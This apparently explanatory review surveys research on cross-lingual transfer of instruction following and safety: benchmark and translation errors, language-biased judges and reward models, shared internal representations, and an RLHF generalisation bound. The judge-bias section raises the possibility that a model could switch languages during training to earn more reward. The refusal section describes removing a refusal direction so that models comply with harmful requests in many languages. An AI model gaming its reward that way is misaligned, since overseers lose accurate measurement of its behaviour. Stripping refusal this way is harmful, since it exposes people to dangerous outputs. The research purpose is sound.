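| Gemma 3 4B | 12.7% | −1.8 | 0.0 | −4.7 | −6.7 |

Gemma 3 4B has a small gap between English and Hindi only because it fails almost everything in both. GPT-6 Luna had a larger gap than the older GPT-5.6 Luna in three of the four languages, so a newer model doesn't always have a smaller gap. The Gemini and GPT models in the table are small versions that Monjur and colleagues ran with reasoning switched off, so the companies' best models would probably do better.

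In one shopping task, a model set the price filter on the English site and bought a suitable item. On the Bengali site it found the product but skipped the filter, then chose something too expensive. One lapse like this ruins a task, so small differences add up. If a model gets each step right with probability $q$, and a task takes $k$ steps with no chance to recover, it succeeds with probability

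$$q^k$$

A model that gets each step right 98.5% of the time finishes 86% of ten-step tasks, and one that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 74%. A difference of 1.5 points per step can therefore produce a gap of 12 points in completed tasks.

Unfamiliar obstacles lowered scores more than unfamiliar languages did. When the researchers added a cookie notice and an advertisement that the model had to dismiss, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score fell from around 80% to below 20% in every language, including English.

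Monjur and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on 450 of the tasks, split equally among the five languages. Success on the remaining tasks rose by about five points overall, and by more in the other four languages than in English. Part of the gap therefore came from a lack of training on such tasks. But because the training included all five languages, we can't tell how much training in English alone would have helped in Amharic.

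### What developers trained on

Outsiders face the same difficulty with almost every released model, because they rarely know how much direct training it had in the language being tested. Aya Expanse 32B scored 70.4% in Hindi on IndicIFEval and 57.6% in Urdu, but no more than 42.7% in any of the other 12 languages. Its predecessor, Aya 23, had Hindi in both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and Cohere presumably used Hindi again, so the high Hindi score is probably due in large part to direct training. Everyday Urdu and Hindi are very similar when spoken, so the Urdu score may reflect transfer, but that depends on how much Urdu Cohere included in training.

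If direct training in a language helps, a model would have scored no higher in that language without that training. A low score is easier to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B scored 28.0% in Odia, so whatever it learned from English and from any Odia examples was not enough for it to do well.

The English score can also mislead, because it may rise more than scores in other languages if developers train models on IFEval's constraints in English. The gap would then look like a failure to transfer general instruction following, when it partly reflects training for an English test. IFBench avoids the familiar constraints, but it is only in English.

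### Refusing harmful requests

IndicIFEval, MaXIFE and LoWAgent do not measure refusals, so a model with a high score in Hindi might refuse all dangerous requests in Hindi or none of them.

A benchmark that measures whether refusal carries over needs the same harmful requests in every language. It also needs harmless requests that resemble them, because a model that refuses everything is useless. Graders need to separate refusals from replies that are too confused to help. A model that is poor at Yoruba may give few dangerous answers in Yoruba without having learned to refuse, so counting only dangerous answers would make its safety training appear to carry over. A later model with better Yoruba and the same safety training could be more dangerous.

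### How a maths test exaggerated the gap

When every problem has a single number as its answer, it is easier to measure how much of a gap between languages comes from the test itself. MGSM has 250 school maths problems in English, with professional translations into ten other languages. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, first ran it in the usual way. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both scored 97.6% in English, but scored 15.2 and 17.6 percentage points lower in French. That was odd, because French is one of the best-supported languages and both models did better in Swahili.

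Some translations changed the problem. One problem asks in English how many girls are not in the scouts, but in German it asks how many are. In another, a discount on every second glass became a discount on each additional glass. A model that solved the German problem correctly would be marked wrong by the answer key.

The program that read the models' answers caused further errors. It deleted commas and treated a full stop as a decimal point, which works for English. French and German answers often use the two marks the other way round, so the program read 2.000 (two thousand) as 2, and 18,00 (eighteen) as 1800. Peter and colleagues corrected both problems and measured the effect of each. The table gives the French scores.

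| French test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Better reading of answers | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| Corrected problems | 90.4% | 88.0% |
| Both changes | 98.8% | 98.4% |

With both changes, each model scored 99.6% in English, and GPT-5's gap between English and French shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three problems. Gemma 3 27B had scored 45.2% in Bengali, mainly because it often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, which the program did not match with the answer key. After both changes, it scored 91.2%.

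The corrections did not remove every gap. This table compares each model's English score with its score in whichever language it did worst.

| Model | Largest gap, original test | Largest gap, corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.2 (French) | 0.8 (French, Bengali) |
| GPT-5 | 17.6 (French) | 1.2 (French, Swahili) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.4 (French) | 1.6 (Thai) |
| GPT-5 Nano | 17.6 (Telugu) | 7.6 (Telugu) |
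| Gemma 3 12B | 20.4 (Bengali) | 12.0 (Swahili) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.0 (Swahili) | 18.4 (Swahili) |

GPT-OSS 20B's gap in French fell from 13.2 points to 2.0, but most of its gap in Swahili remained. For weaker models, some of the difference between languages is evidently real.

The original errors made mathematical ability seem to carry over less well than it does, but the corrections may make it seem to carry over slightly better than it does. Peter and colleagues looked for problems that most strong models got wrong in a language, had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again, and repeated this or reworded the problem until the models could solve it. If models failed on an accurate translation because of its wording, this procedure would have replaced it with an easier one. The strongest models also score so close to 100% that the test can no longer detect small differences. Peter and colleagues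 acknowledge that harder problems might bring back some of the gap.

Their results don't mean that most of the IndicIFEval gap comes from errors in the benchmark. Jayakumar and colleagues had native speakers reject bad translations and changed the checking program to split Indic text into words and sentences properly. Only one person checked each language, though, so some errors will have got through.

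### Judges that are more generous in some languages

Model judges grade the answers that no program can check. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether such grades mean the same thing in different languages. The study gave four model judges and four reward models the same requests and answers in 23 languages. A fair evaluator would give each answer the same score in every language.

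The average grade on a 1-to-5 scale varied by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to get the highest scores, while English, French and Italian were near the bottom. Among reward models, the rank correlation between a language's score and its share of web text was −0.81, where −1 would mean that scores always rose as languages became rarer. Poor translation is an unlikely explanation, since it should lower scores.

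This bias is easy to miss because researchers usually check evaluators on pairs of answers. In a simplified version of Zhou and colleagues' model, an evaluator gives answer $x$ in language $\ell$ the score

$$s(x,\ell)=q(x)+b(\ell)$$

where $q$ depends on the content and $b$ only on the language. When the evaluator compares two answers in the same language, $b$ cancels:

$$s(x_1,\ell)-s(x_2,\ell)=q(x_1)-q(x_2)$$

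An evaluator can therefore pick the better answer every time and still score Hindi answers far higher than English answers of the same quality. Ordinary reward-model training does not correct this, because the Bradley–Terry loss also depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt.

The bias does matter when a developer accepts every answer above a fixed score. Skywork-LLaMA-8B, a reward model, scored the better answer higher in 93% of English pairs about safety and 87% of Ukrainian ones. But with the same cut-off for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For a request to explain why free speech leads to hate speech, a reply that went along with the premise scored −4.51 in English, below the cut-off, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

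Two newer judges had the same bias. On the safety questions, GPT-4.1-mini's acceptance rate differed by 19.6 points between its most and least favoured languages, and Qwen3-32B's differed by 32.7 points. Someone using such scores to test safety could wrongly conclude that a model behaves as well in Ukrainian as in English. More generally, comparing a judge's absolute grades across languages makes good behaviour seem to carry over better than it does.

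Comparisons within one language are safer. Dang and colleagues' judge compared two answers to the same prompt, so a fixed bonus for the language would have cancelled out. The same is true of Kew and colleagues' comparisons between training mixtures, as long as the grades were for the same test language.

During reinforcement learning, a model that can reply in several languages might earn more reward by switching to one that the reward model scores higher. Zhou and colleagues warn of this but did not test it. English answers received the lowest average reward in their experiments, so this bias would push a model away from English, whereas InstructGPT tended to switch to it. But every answer they scored was in the same language as its prompt, so the results can't show how a reward model would score an English reply to a Swedish request.

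The cause is only partly clear. Reward models gave higher scores in languages where the underlying language model assigned the text lower probability, which might mean that uncertainty inflates their scores. Within a single language, however, less probable chat answers usually got lower scores. Subtracting a separate correction for each language reduced the differences in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average, so a fixed bonus for each language explains much of the differences, but not all.

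### How often judges pick the better answer

A judge can also make ordinary mistakes. M-RewardBench measures these with translated pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, so guessing would score 50%. *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 4B Qwen3 model picked the better answer in 84.5% of pairs on M-RewardBench, which covers 23 languages, and 88.0% on the English original. An 8B Qwen3 model scored 86.6% and 88.8%.

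If such mistakes are random, they pull every win rate towards 50%. Suppose that one model's answers really are better in a share $p$ of comparisons and that the judge is right with probability $a$. The measured win rate is then

$$\tfrac12+(2a-1)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

If the true win rate were 60%, the 4B model's accuracy would give a measured rate of 57.6% in English and 56.9% across the 23 languages. The difference is small, but a judge that was right only 70% of the time would give 54%. In languages that the judge handles badly, random mistakes therefore hide some of the benefit of training and make transfer look weaker than it is, and they also hide some of any harm.

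An average over 23 languages can also hide that a judge is much less accurate in one of them. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) evaluates judges separately in English, Spanish and Basque, using two sets of answers that already had scores from 1 to 5. GPT-4o wrote each RECON answer to deserve a particular score, while three people scored each FLASK answer. The table gives the correlation between the judges' scores and the existing ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement. None of the judges had extra training for the task.

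| Judge and test | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, RECON | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2, FLASK | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, FLASK | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RECON | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

Agreement was highest in English in every row, but the drop in other languages varied a lot. For GPT-5.2, switching from English to Basque on FLASK made less difference than switching from RECON's artificial answers to answers that people had scored. Even in English, GPT-5.2's typical error on FLASK was about 1.2 points on the five-point scale.

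The measured drop on FLASK may be larger than the real one, because people scored the English answers, and the Spanish and Basque versions are unedited machine translations. If translation made an answer worse, a judge would be right to give it a lower score, but that would look like disagreement with the human scores. On RECON, where professional translators corrected the text, GPT-5.2 still did clearly worse in Basque.

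The language of the grading instructions also mattered. On RECON, judges agreed better with the existing scores when the grading criteria stayed in English and only the request and the answer were in Spanish or Basque, though on FLASK the choice made little difference. Anugraha and colleagues also found that English was the best language for instructing a judge. Researchers who translate the criteria along with the rest may therefore get less reliable grades.

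Extra training did not reliably improve judges on new material. Zubiaga and colleagues fine-tuned Latxa 70B, a Llama model adapted to Basque, on 100,000 graded examples in each of the three languages. Its correlation in Basque rose from 0.75 to 0.83 on RECON, which resembles the training data, but fell from 0.42 to 0.34 on FLASK. After fine-tuning, the judge gave the top score more often and agreed less with people about whether answers were harmless. Before using such a judge to measure refusals in Basque, researchers would need to compare its verdicts with those of Basque speakers on the same kind of request.

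## Explanations of transfer from theory and from inside the models

Jan Leike, an InstructGPT researcher, later wrote on Twitter that the models followed instructions in other languages even though their training was almost entirely in English. He said that OpenAI still didn't know why and that he wished someone would figure it out.

An online discussion of his remark separated two questions: why a model like GPT-3 can use French at all, and why fine-tuning on English requests changes how it responds to French ones. GPT-3 replied to a French request for a story with more writing assignments in good French, so knowing a language isn't enough to make a model follow instructions in it. This counts against the view of some participants that only the ability was mysterious, and that a model that knows French would naturally follow French instructions too.

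### The simplest rule that fits

One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model the simplest rule that fits the training examples, which is to follow instructions. The rule isn't specific to any language, so it also applies in French. The participant who proposed this compared it to an AI that learns to drive red cars and can then drive blue ones, and could think of no other plausible rule the model might have learned.

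Other rules fit the English training data equally well, such as "follow instructions and answer in English", which describes what InstructGPT did with the Swedish prompt. English data can't distinguish between such rules, just as English rewards couldn't distinguish between equally rewarded policies. The explanation therefore depends on which rule was easier to learn, which depends on how the model represents requests. If a French request and its English translation lead to nearly the same internal state, a rule that ignores language is easy to learn, but if the two states are very different, learning to follow English instructions may do little for French ones.

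Another participant objected that being unsurprised by a result is different from explaining it. Prehistoric hunter-gatherers would not have been surprised when lightning started a fire, but they did not know how it did so. A good explanation should also predict where transfer fails, and the simplicity of the rule "follow instructions" does not predict a difference between Yoruba and French, because the rule is equally simple for both.

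It doesn't predict uneven results in well-supported languages either. *Imperative Interference* (2026), a test of four models on 22 instructions, found that Spanish translations lowered a Haiku model's average compliance score from 0.853 to 0.736 but raised a Mistral model's from 0.726 to 0.788. Haiku followed one instruction perfectly in English and never in Mandarin. These models may have had direct training in all four languages, so the results don't measure transfer, but they do show that a model can be proficient in two languages and still follow an instruction in only one of them.

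### Circuits that languages share

Another answer in the same discussion is based on the model's circuits, the parts of the network that carry out particular computations. On this account, early layers turn French text into a largely language-independent form, middle layers compute a response, and late layers turn that response into French. Fine-tuning on English mostly changes the middle layers, so it also changes how the model responds to French.

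This account makes testable predictions. Translations of the same sentence should produce similar internal states, the model should use what those states have in common, and fine-tuning should change those shared features. Transfer should also be weaker in languages that share less with English. One participant questioned whether anyone had established that RLHF changes abstract circuits.

### Do translations produce similar states?

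At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. To compare two languages, researchers feed the model the same sentences in both and collect the states in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per sentence. A common measure of similarity is centered kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\text{HSIC}(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(X,X)\,\text{HSIC}(Y,Y)}}$$

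HSIC measures how strongly two sets of states depend on each other. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and is high if sentences with similar states in English also have similar states in French. Rotating all the states of one language together doesn't change it.

In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) compared CKA with other measures in 21 base models from five families. They fine-tuned each model on English data for five tasks, such as reading comprehension and sorting texts by topic, and tested it in up to nine other languages. They then checked whether similar states correlated with high scores.

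| Measure | Median correlation across languages within a model | Models where it was positive | Correlation across the 21 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.47 | 18 | 0.14 |
| Neuron correlation | 0.77 | 20 | 0.84 |
| Local overlap | 0.68 | 20 | 0.90 |

Neuron correlation measures how similarly individual neurons respond to a sentence and its translation. Local overlap is the number of languages represented among the five nearest neighbours of each token's state. In the first column of figures, CKA and neuron correlation measure similarity to English, the language of the fine-tuning data, while in the last column they are averages over all pairs of languages.

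The results fit the prediction that languages closer to English inside the model benefit more from English training. With only nine languages, a correlation of 0.47 in one model could easily be chance. It is harder to attribute 18 positive results out of 21 to chance, even though models from the same family resemble each other.

The correlations may arise because a language with more pretraining text has states closer to English and also scores higher on any test. Holmström and colleagues ruled out shared pieces of words as the main explanation, but they couldn't check the amount of text, because detailed figures for each language are public for only one of the five model families. The ten languages in the study are also all fairly well resourced, and the tasks don't involve writing an answer to an open-ended request.

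The results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a sharing score of 0.90 out of 1 on another measure, which first reduces the states to their main directions of variation. But at the layers with high scores, this reduction kept only two directions. A simple classifier couldn't identify the language from those two, though it was 96–99% accurate using the discarded directions.

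So the layers where languages seem most alike still contain information about the language. A model could use that information to learn a rule that applies only to English, which weakens the argument that only a rule that ignores the language is easy to learn.

### Moving a fact from an English model to a German one

Similar hidden states might have no effect on what a model does. To test this with activation patching, researchers save a hidden state from one prompt and substitute it for the corresponding state while the model processes another prompt. If the answer changes in the expected direction, the state carries information that the model uses.

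Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, patched states between models that had each learned a single language. The non-English training texts contained at most 0.1% English. The models had separate vocabularies and weights, so there was no reason for their states to use the same coordinates. The researchers therefore looked for a rotation $W$ that brings the English states $X$ as close as possible to the German states $Y$ for the same sentences:

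$$W^\star=\arg\min_{W^\top W=I}\lVert XW-Y\rVert_F^2$$

A rotation keeps all distances and angles the same, so it can align the two sets of states only if they already have much the same shape. On average over 36 language pairs, a sentence's rotated state was closest to the state of its correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation.

For the patching test, the researchers gave the English model a prompt about one country's capital and the German model a German prompt about another's. They took the English model's state at the country's name, rotated it and inserted it at the country's name in the German model. In 85% of 870 cases, the German model then gave a higher probability to the capital that matched the English prompt. Inserting one of the German model's own states worked in 98% of cases, and inserting a random state worked in about 50%.

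Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the German model's prediction, but the 85% success rate includes any rise in the probability of the English prompt's answer. If the English prompt was about Italy and the German one about France, raising Rome's probability from 1% to 2% would count as a success even if the German model still answered Paris. For each target language, they also reported the starting layer that gave the best results. Success rates for the other four languages were as low as 66%.

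The experiment is still good evidence that models can develop compatible representations just by learning from text about the same world. That helps explain why a model trained mostly on English can make good use of its French. It is weaker evidence about English fine-tuning, because none of these models had learned to follow instructions and the patches carried facts.

The results are mildly encouraging for smaller languages. The English model's internal states also resembled those of the Swahili, Tagalog, Uzbek and Amharic models, with CKA scores of about 0.8. But each of those models had about as much training data as the English one. Across the main set of languages, similarity fell steadily as the amount of training text decreased, so the states of a model for a language with very little text may well be less similar to the English model's. The researchers didn't try patching in the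 four smaller languages.

### A shared computation without matching concepts

For English fine-tuning to carry over directly to French, matching concepts must already align inside the multilingual model, because no researcher is there to rotate its French states into English coordinates. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) shows that sharing a computation across languages does not guarantee this alignment.

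In one experiment, small models learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, here after 112. They learned it in two artificial languages that shared no symbols. When the models learned only addition, they came to use almost the same part of their internal state for answers in both languages. Removing the part used for one language lowered accuracy in the other by 98.9 percentage points. Yet the state for "seven" in one language did not resemble the state for "seven" in the other.

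Addition alone doesn't determine which number is which. If we double every number, $3+4=7$ becomes $6+8=14$, which is also correct. There are 12,656 ways to relabel the numbers that keep all the additions true, so a model can answer every addition question correctly in both languages without matching each number in one language to the same number in the other. Subtraction identifies zero, because any number minus itself is zero. Asking which of two numbers is larger identifies all of them.

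The researchers then fine-tuned the models in one language to recognise whether an answer was zero, or whether it was one, and tested them in the other language. Guessing would score 50%.

| Operations learned first | Similarity of matching numbers | Recognising zero | Recognising one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.02 | 49% | 49% |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.04 | 81% | 52% |
| Addition and the larger of two numbers | 0.84 | 78% | 77% |

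Subtraction aligned zero across the two languages but hardly any other number, and only the ability to recognise zero transferred. Learning addition twice under different task labels didn't help, so the extra relations mattered, not just the extra training.

This is the clearest evidence here of a mechanism that makes transfer succeed for one concept and fail for another. Shared names, translated texts and many other clues also link real languages, so the gaps should be smaller. Riemenschneider and Frank expect rare concepts and low-resource languages to line up less reliably, because a model sees too few of their relations to other things, but they didn't test this on real languages.

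Training a model on a second language can also change how it represents the first. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models of the same design, either on English alone or on English and one of eight other languages. They measured where 1,000 English concepts fell on 50 scales, such as whether "wedding dress" was closer to red or to white. In all 32 comparisons, adding a language shifted the concepts more than retraining on English alone with a different random seed did. On average, the shifts were largest in the middle layers, where language should matter least according to the shared-circuit account. But the experiment measured only representations, so it doesn't show whether the models would have answered requests differently.

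### What instruction tuning changes

The experiments above are mostly about facts, classification or arithmetic. To explain transfer in InstructGPT, researchers also need to know what training on instructions and preferences changes inside a model.

Such training doesn't seem to need to create much new sharing between languages. When Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned their models on English tasks, local overlap typically changed by only 0.02, although it rose by up to 0.29 in one model. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found no consistent change in how similar the circuits for subject–verb agreement were across languages. Both results fit the idea that fine-tuning uses connections from pretraining. However, a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects may have little to do with whether a model answers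 a request.

In some cases, however, training did change the amount of sharing. The smallest BLOOM model's local overlap rose from 0.25 to 0.37 after instruction tuning, and overlap also rose in the larger ones. But their tuning data covered 46 languages, so these increases don't show what tuning on English would do.

*CoCo-CoLa* (2025) examined which weights changed when Llama models were fine-tuned on datasets that differed only in language. In every language, the attention modules, which pass information between tokens, changed a lot in the later layers. In the two Llama 3.2 models, the modules that process each token separately also changed substantially in those layers, except after English training. This may mean that English fine-tuning leaves some parts that help a model write in other languages largely unchanged, which would fit the models' tendency to slip into English. The 8-billion-parameter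 Llama 3.1 model didn't follow this pattern, and the size of a weight change doesn't show what the change does.

The training method may matter too. *PolyFact* (2026) reports on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to recall facts consistently across languages. Supervised fine-tuning barely changed its language-specific neurons, while the reinforcement-learning method GRPO produced many more neurons that respond mainly to English. The researchers didn't switch these neurons off, so it isn't clear whether the neurons affected the answers. The rewards also weren't based on human preferences.

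*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that DPO, a form of preference training, makes toxic features harder to detect in a model's early layers and shifts them to later ones. This partly conflicts with the idea that training changes only a shared middle section of the model. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) cites an Anthropic analysis suggesting that models may encode preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness in separate parts of their states. If so, either set of preferences could carry over to French without the other.

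### Adding the effect of instruction tuning to a new language

A more direct test is to take the changes that instruction tuning made to one model and add them to another. *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (2025) does this for models further trained on Galician, Swahili or Urdu, using the kind of task arithmetic that Valero and colleagues used for Basque. The researchers report that the combined models could follow user instructions. Scores on XNLI, the inference test, improved in all three languages. School mathematics scores rose for Swahili and Urdu but fell for Galician, and scores on exam questions fell for Urdu and Galician.

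These results suggest that instruction tuning makes changes that are partly separate from knowledge of a particular language. Valero and colleagues found something similar when they merged the weights of models for several languages at once. The merged models beat the ordinary tuned model in almost every language on multiple-choice tests and translation. But the tuned models in both studies may have been trained on multilingual instruction data, so the added weights could reflect more than training on English examples. The tests also provide little evidence about open-ended requests like the one for a frog story.

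### Refusal as a test case

Of all trained behaviours, researchers have the clearest internal evidence about refusing harmful requests. Earlier work found that a single direction in a model's hidden states controls refusal, and that removing it makes the model comply. A later study found that removing a direction taken from any language with good safety training also made the model comply in other languages.

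*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) tested this in languages with less text and found that transfer depends on the source language. Refusal directions from English and Belarusian worked in many other languages. Directions from Bashkir and Tajik, in which the models' safety training worked badly, had little or no effect in any language. The similarity between two languages' directions didn't reliably predict whether one would work in the other language.

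The earlier study found that models often don't clearly separate harmful requests from harmless ones in languages other than English, which may explain why a shared direction isn't enough. A model may therefore have a way to refuse that works in every language but not recognise when to use it. That may be part of why training against toxic wording carried over more easily. Following instructions also requires a model to recognise a request before it can decide to answer it.

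None of these studies traces how human feedback in English affects the way a model follows French instructions. A good test would be to give the same French request for a story to a base model and a copy fine-tuned only on English, then patch internal states from the tuned copy into the base model one layer at a time. It would be strong evidence for the shared-circuit account if states from the middle layers made the base model write the story, and if states from the same request in English worked nearly as well.

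### A mathematical guarantee and its conditions

Theory can also say when feedback on some prompts is enough for good answers to others. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a bound for a simplified model. They assume that a fixed list of features $f(x,y)$ describes each prompt and answer, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features:

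$$r(x,y)=\langle\theta^*,f(x,y)\rangle$$

Training adjusts the policy's weights $\theta$ to achieve a high reward without moving the policy too far from a reference model. Training uses the true reward for every answer, so the bound doesn't account for the errors of a reward model learned from human comparisons.

The main condition is called feature coverage. Let $V_S$ be a matrix that records how the features vary among answers to the training prompts. For every possible prompt and answer, the features must take the form

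$$f(x,y)=V_S\,b+\rho,\qquad \lVert\rho\rVert\le\varepsilon_n$$

The vector $b$ can differ for each prompt and answer, and $\rho$ is the part the training prompts don't cover, which has to shrink at least as fast as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training prompts. New answers may therefore combine features in new ways, but nearly all their features must already have varied during training.

Under these conditions, the gap between the trained policy and the best possible one shrinks roughly in proportion to

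$$n^{-1/2}$$

Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many prompts, apart from slowly changing logarithmic factors. The bound contains constants that are unknown for real language models, so it can't be used to predict how good a policy OpenAI should have got from its 31,000 prompts. Li and colleagues checked the rate only in simulations with a few dozen features. Their analysis also assumes that a model's features stay fixed, but real training changes them.

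The bound covers only the average result on new prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts, so a policy trained on English requests has a guarantee only for other English requests.

The same equations do show what transfer to French would require. When training has finished in this simplified setting, $V_S(\theta^*-\theta)=0$. Because $V_S$ is symmetric, the error in the reward that the policy's weights imply for a French answer is

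$$\langle\theta^*-\theta,\;V_S\,b+\rho\rangle=\langle\theta^*-\theta,\;\rho\rangle$$

The error comes only from the part of the French answer that English training doesn't cover. If English training covers all the features that matter in French, the policy assigns the right values to French answers without having been trained on any. This makes the shared-circuit idea precise, but experiments are needed to determine whether French is covered. The earlier warning that many reward models can fit the same feedback and differ elsewhere doesn't apply to the linear model under coverage, because that assumption rules out such differences.

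Suppose there are just two features, whether an answer does what the user asked and whether it is in the user's language. If the training prompts and answers are all in English, the second feature never varies, so training provides no information about how much it matters. The first feature does vary, so the policy learns to do what the user asks. Reinforcement learning would then make the policy more likely to answer a Swedish request for a story with a story, but would leave its preference between Swedish and English as it was after supervised fine-tuning.
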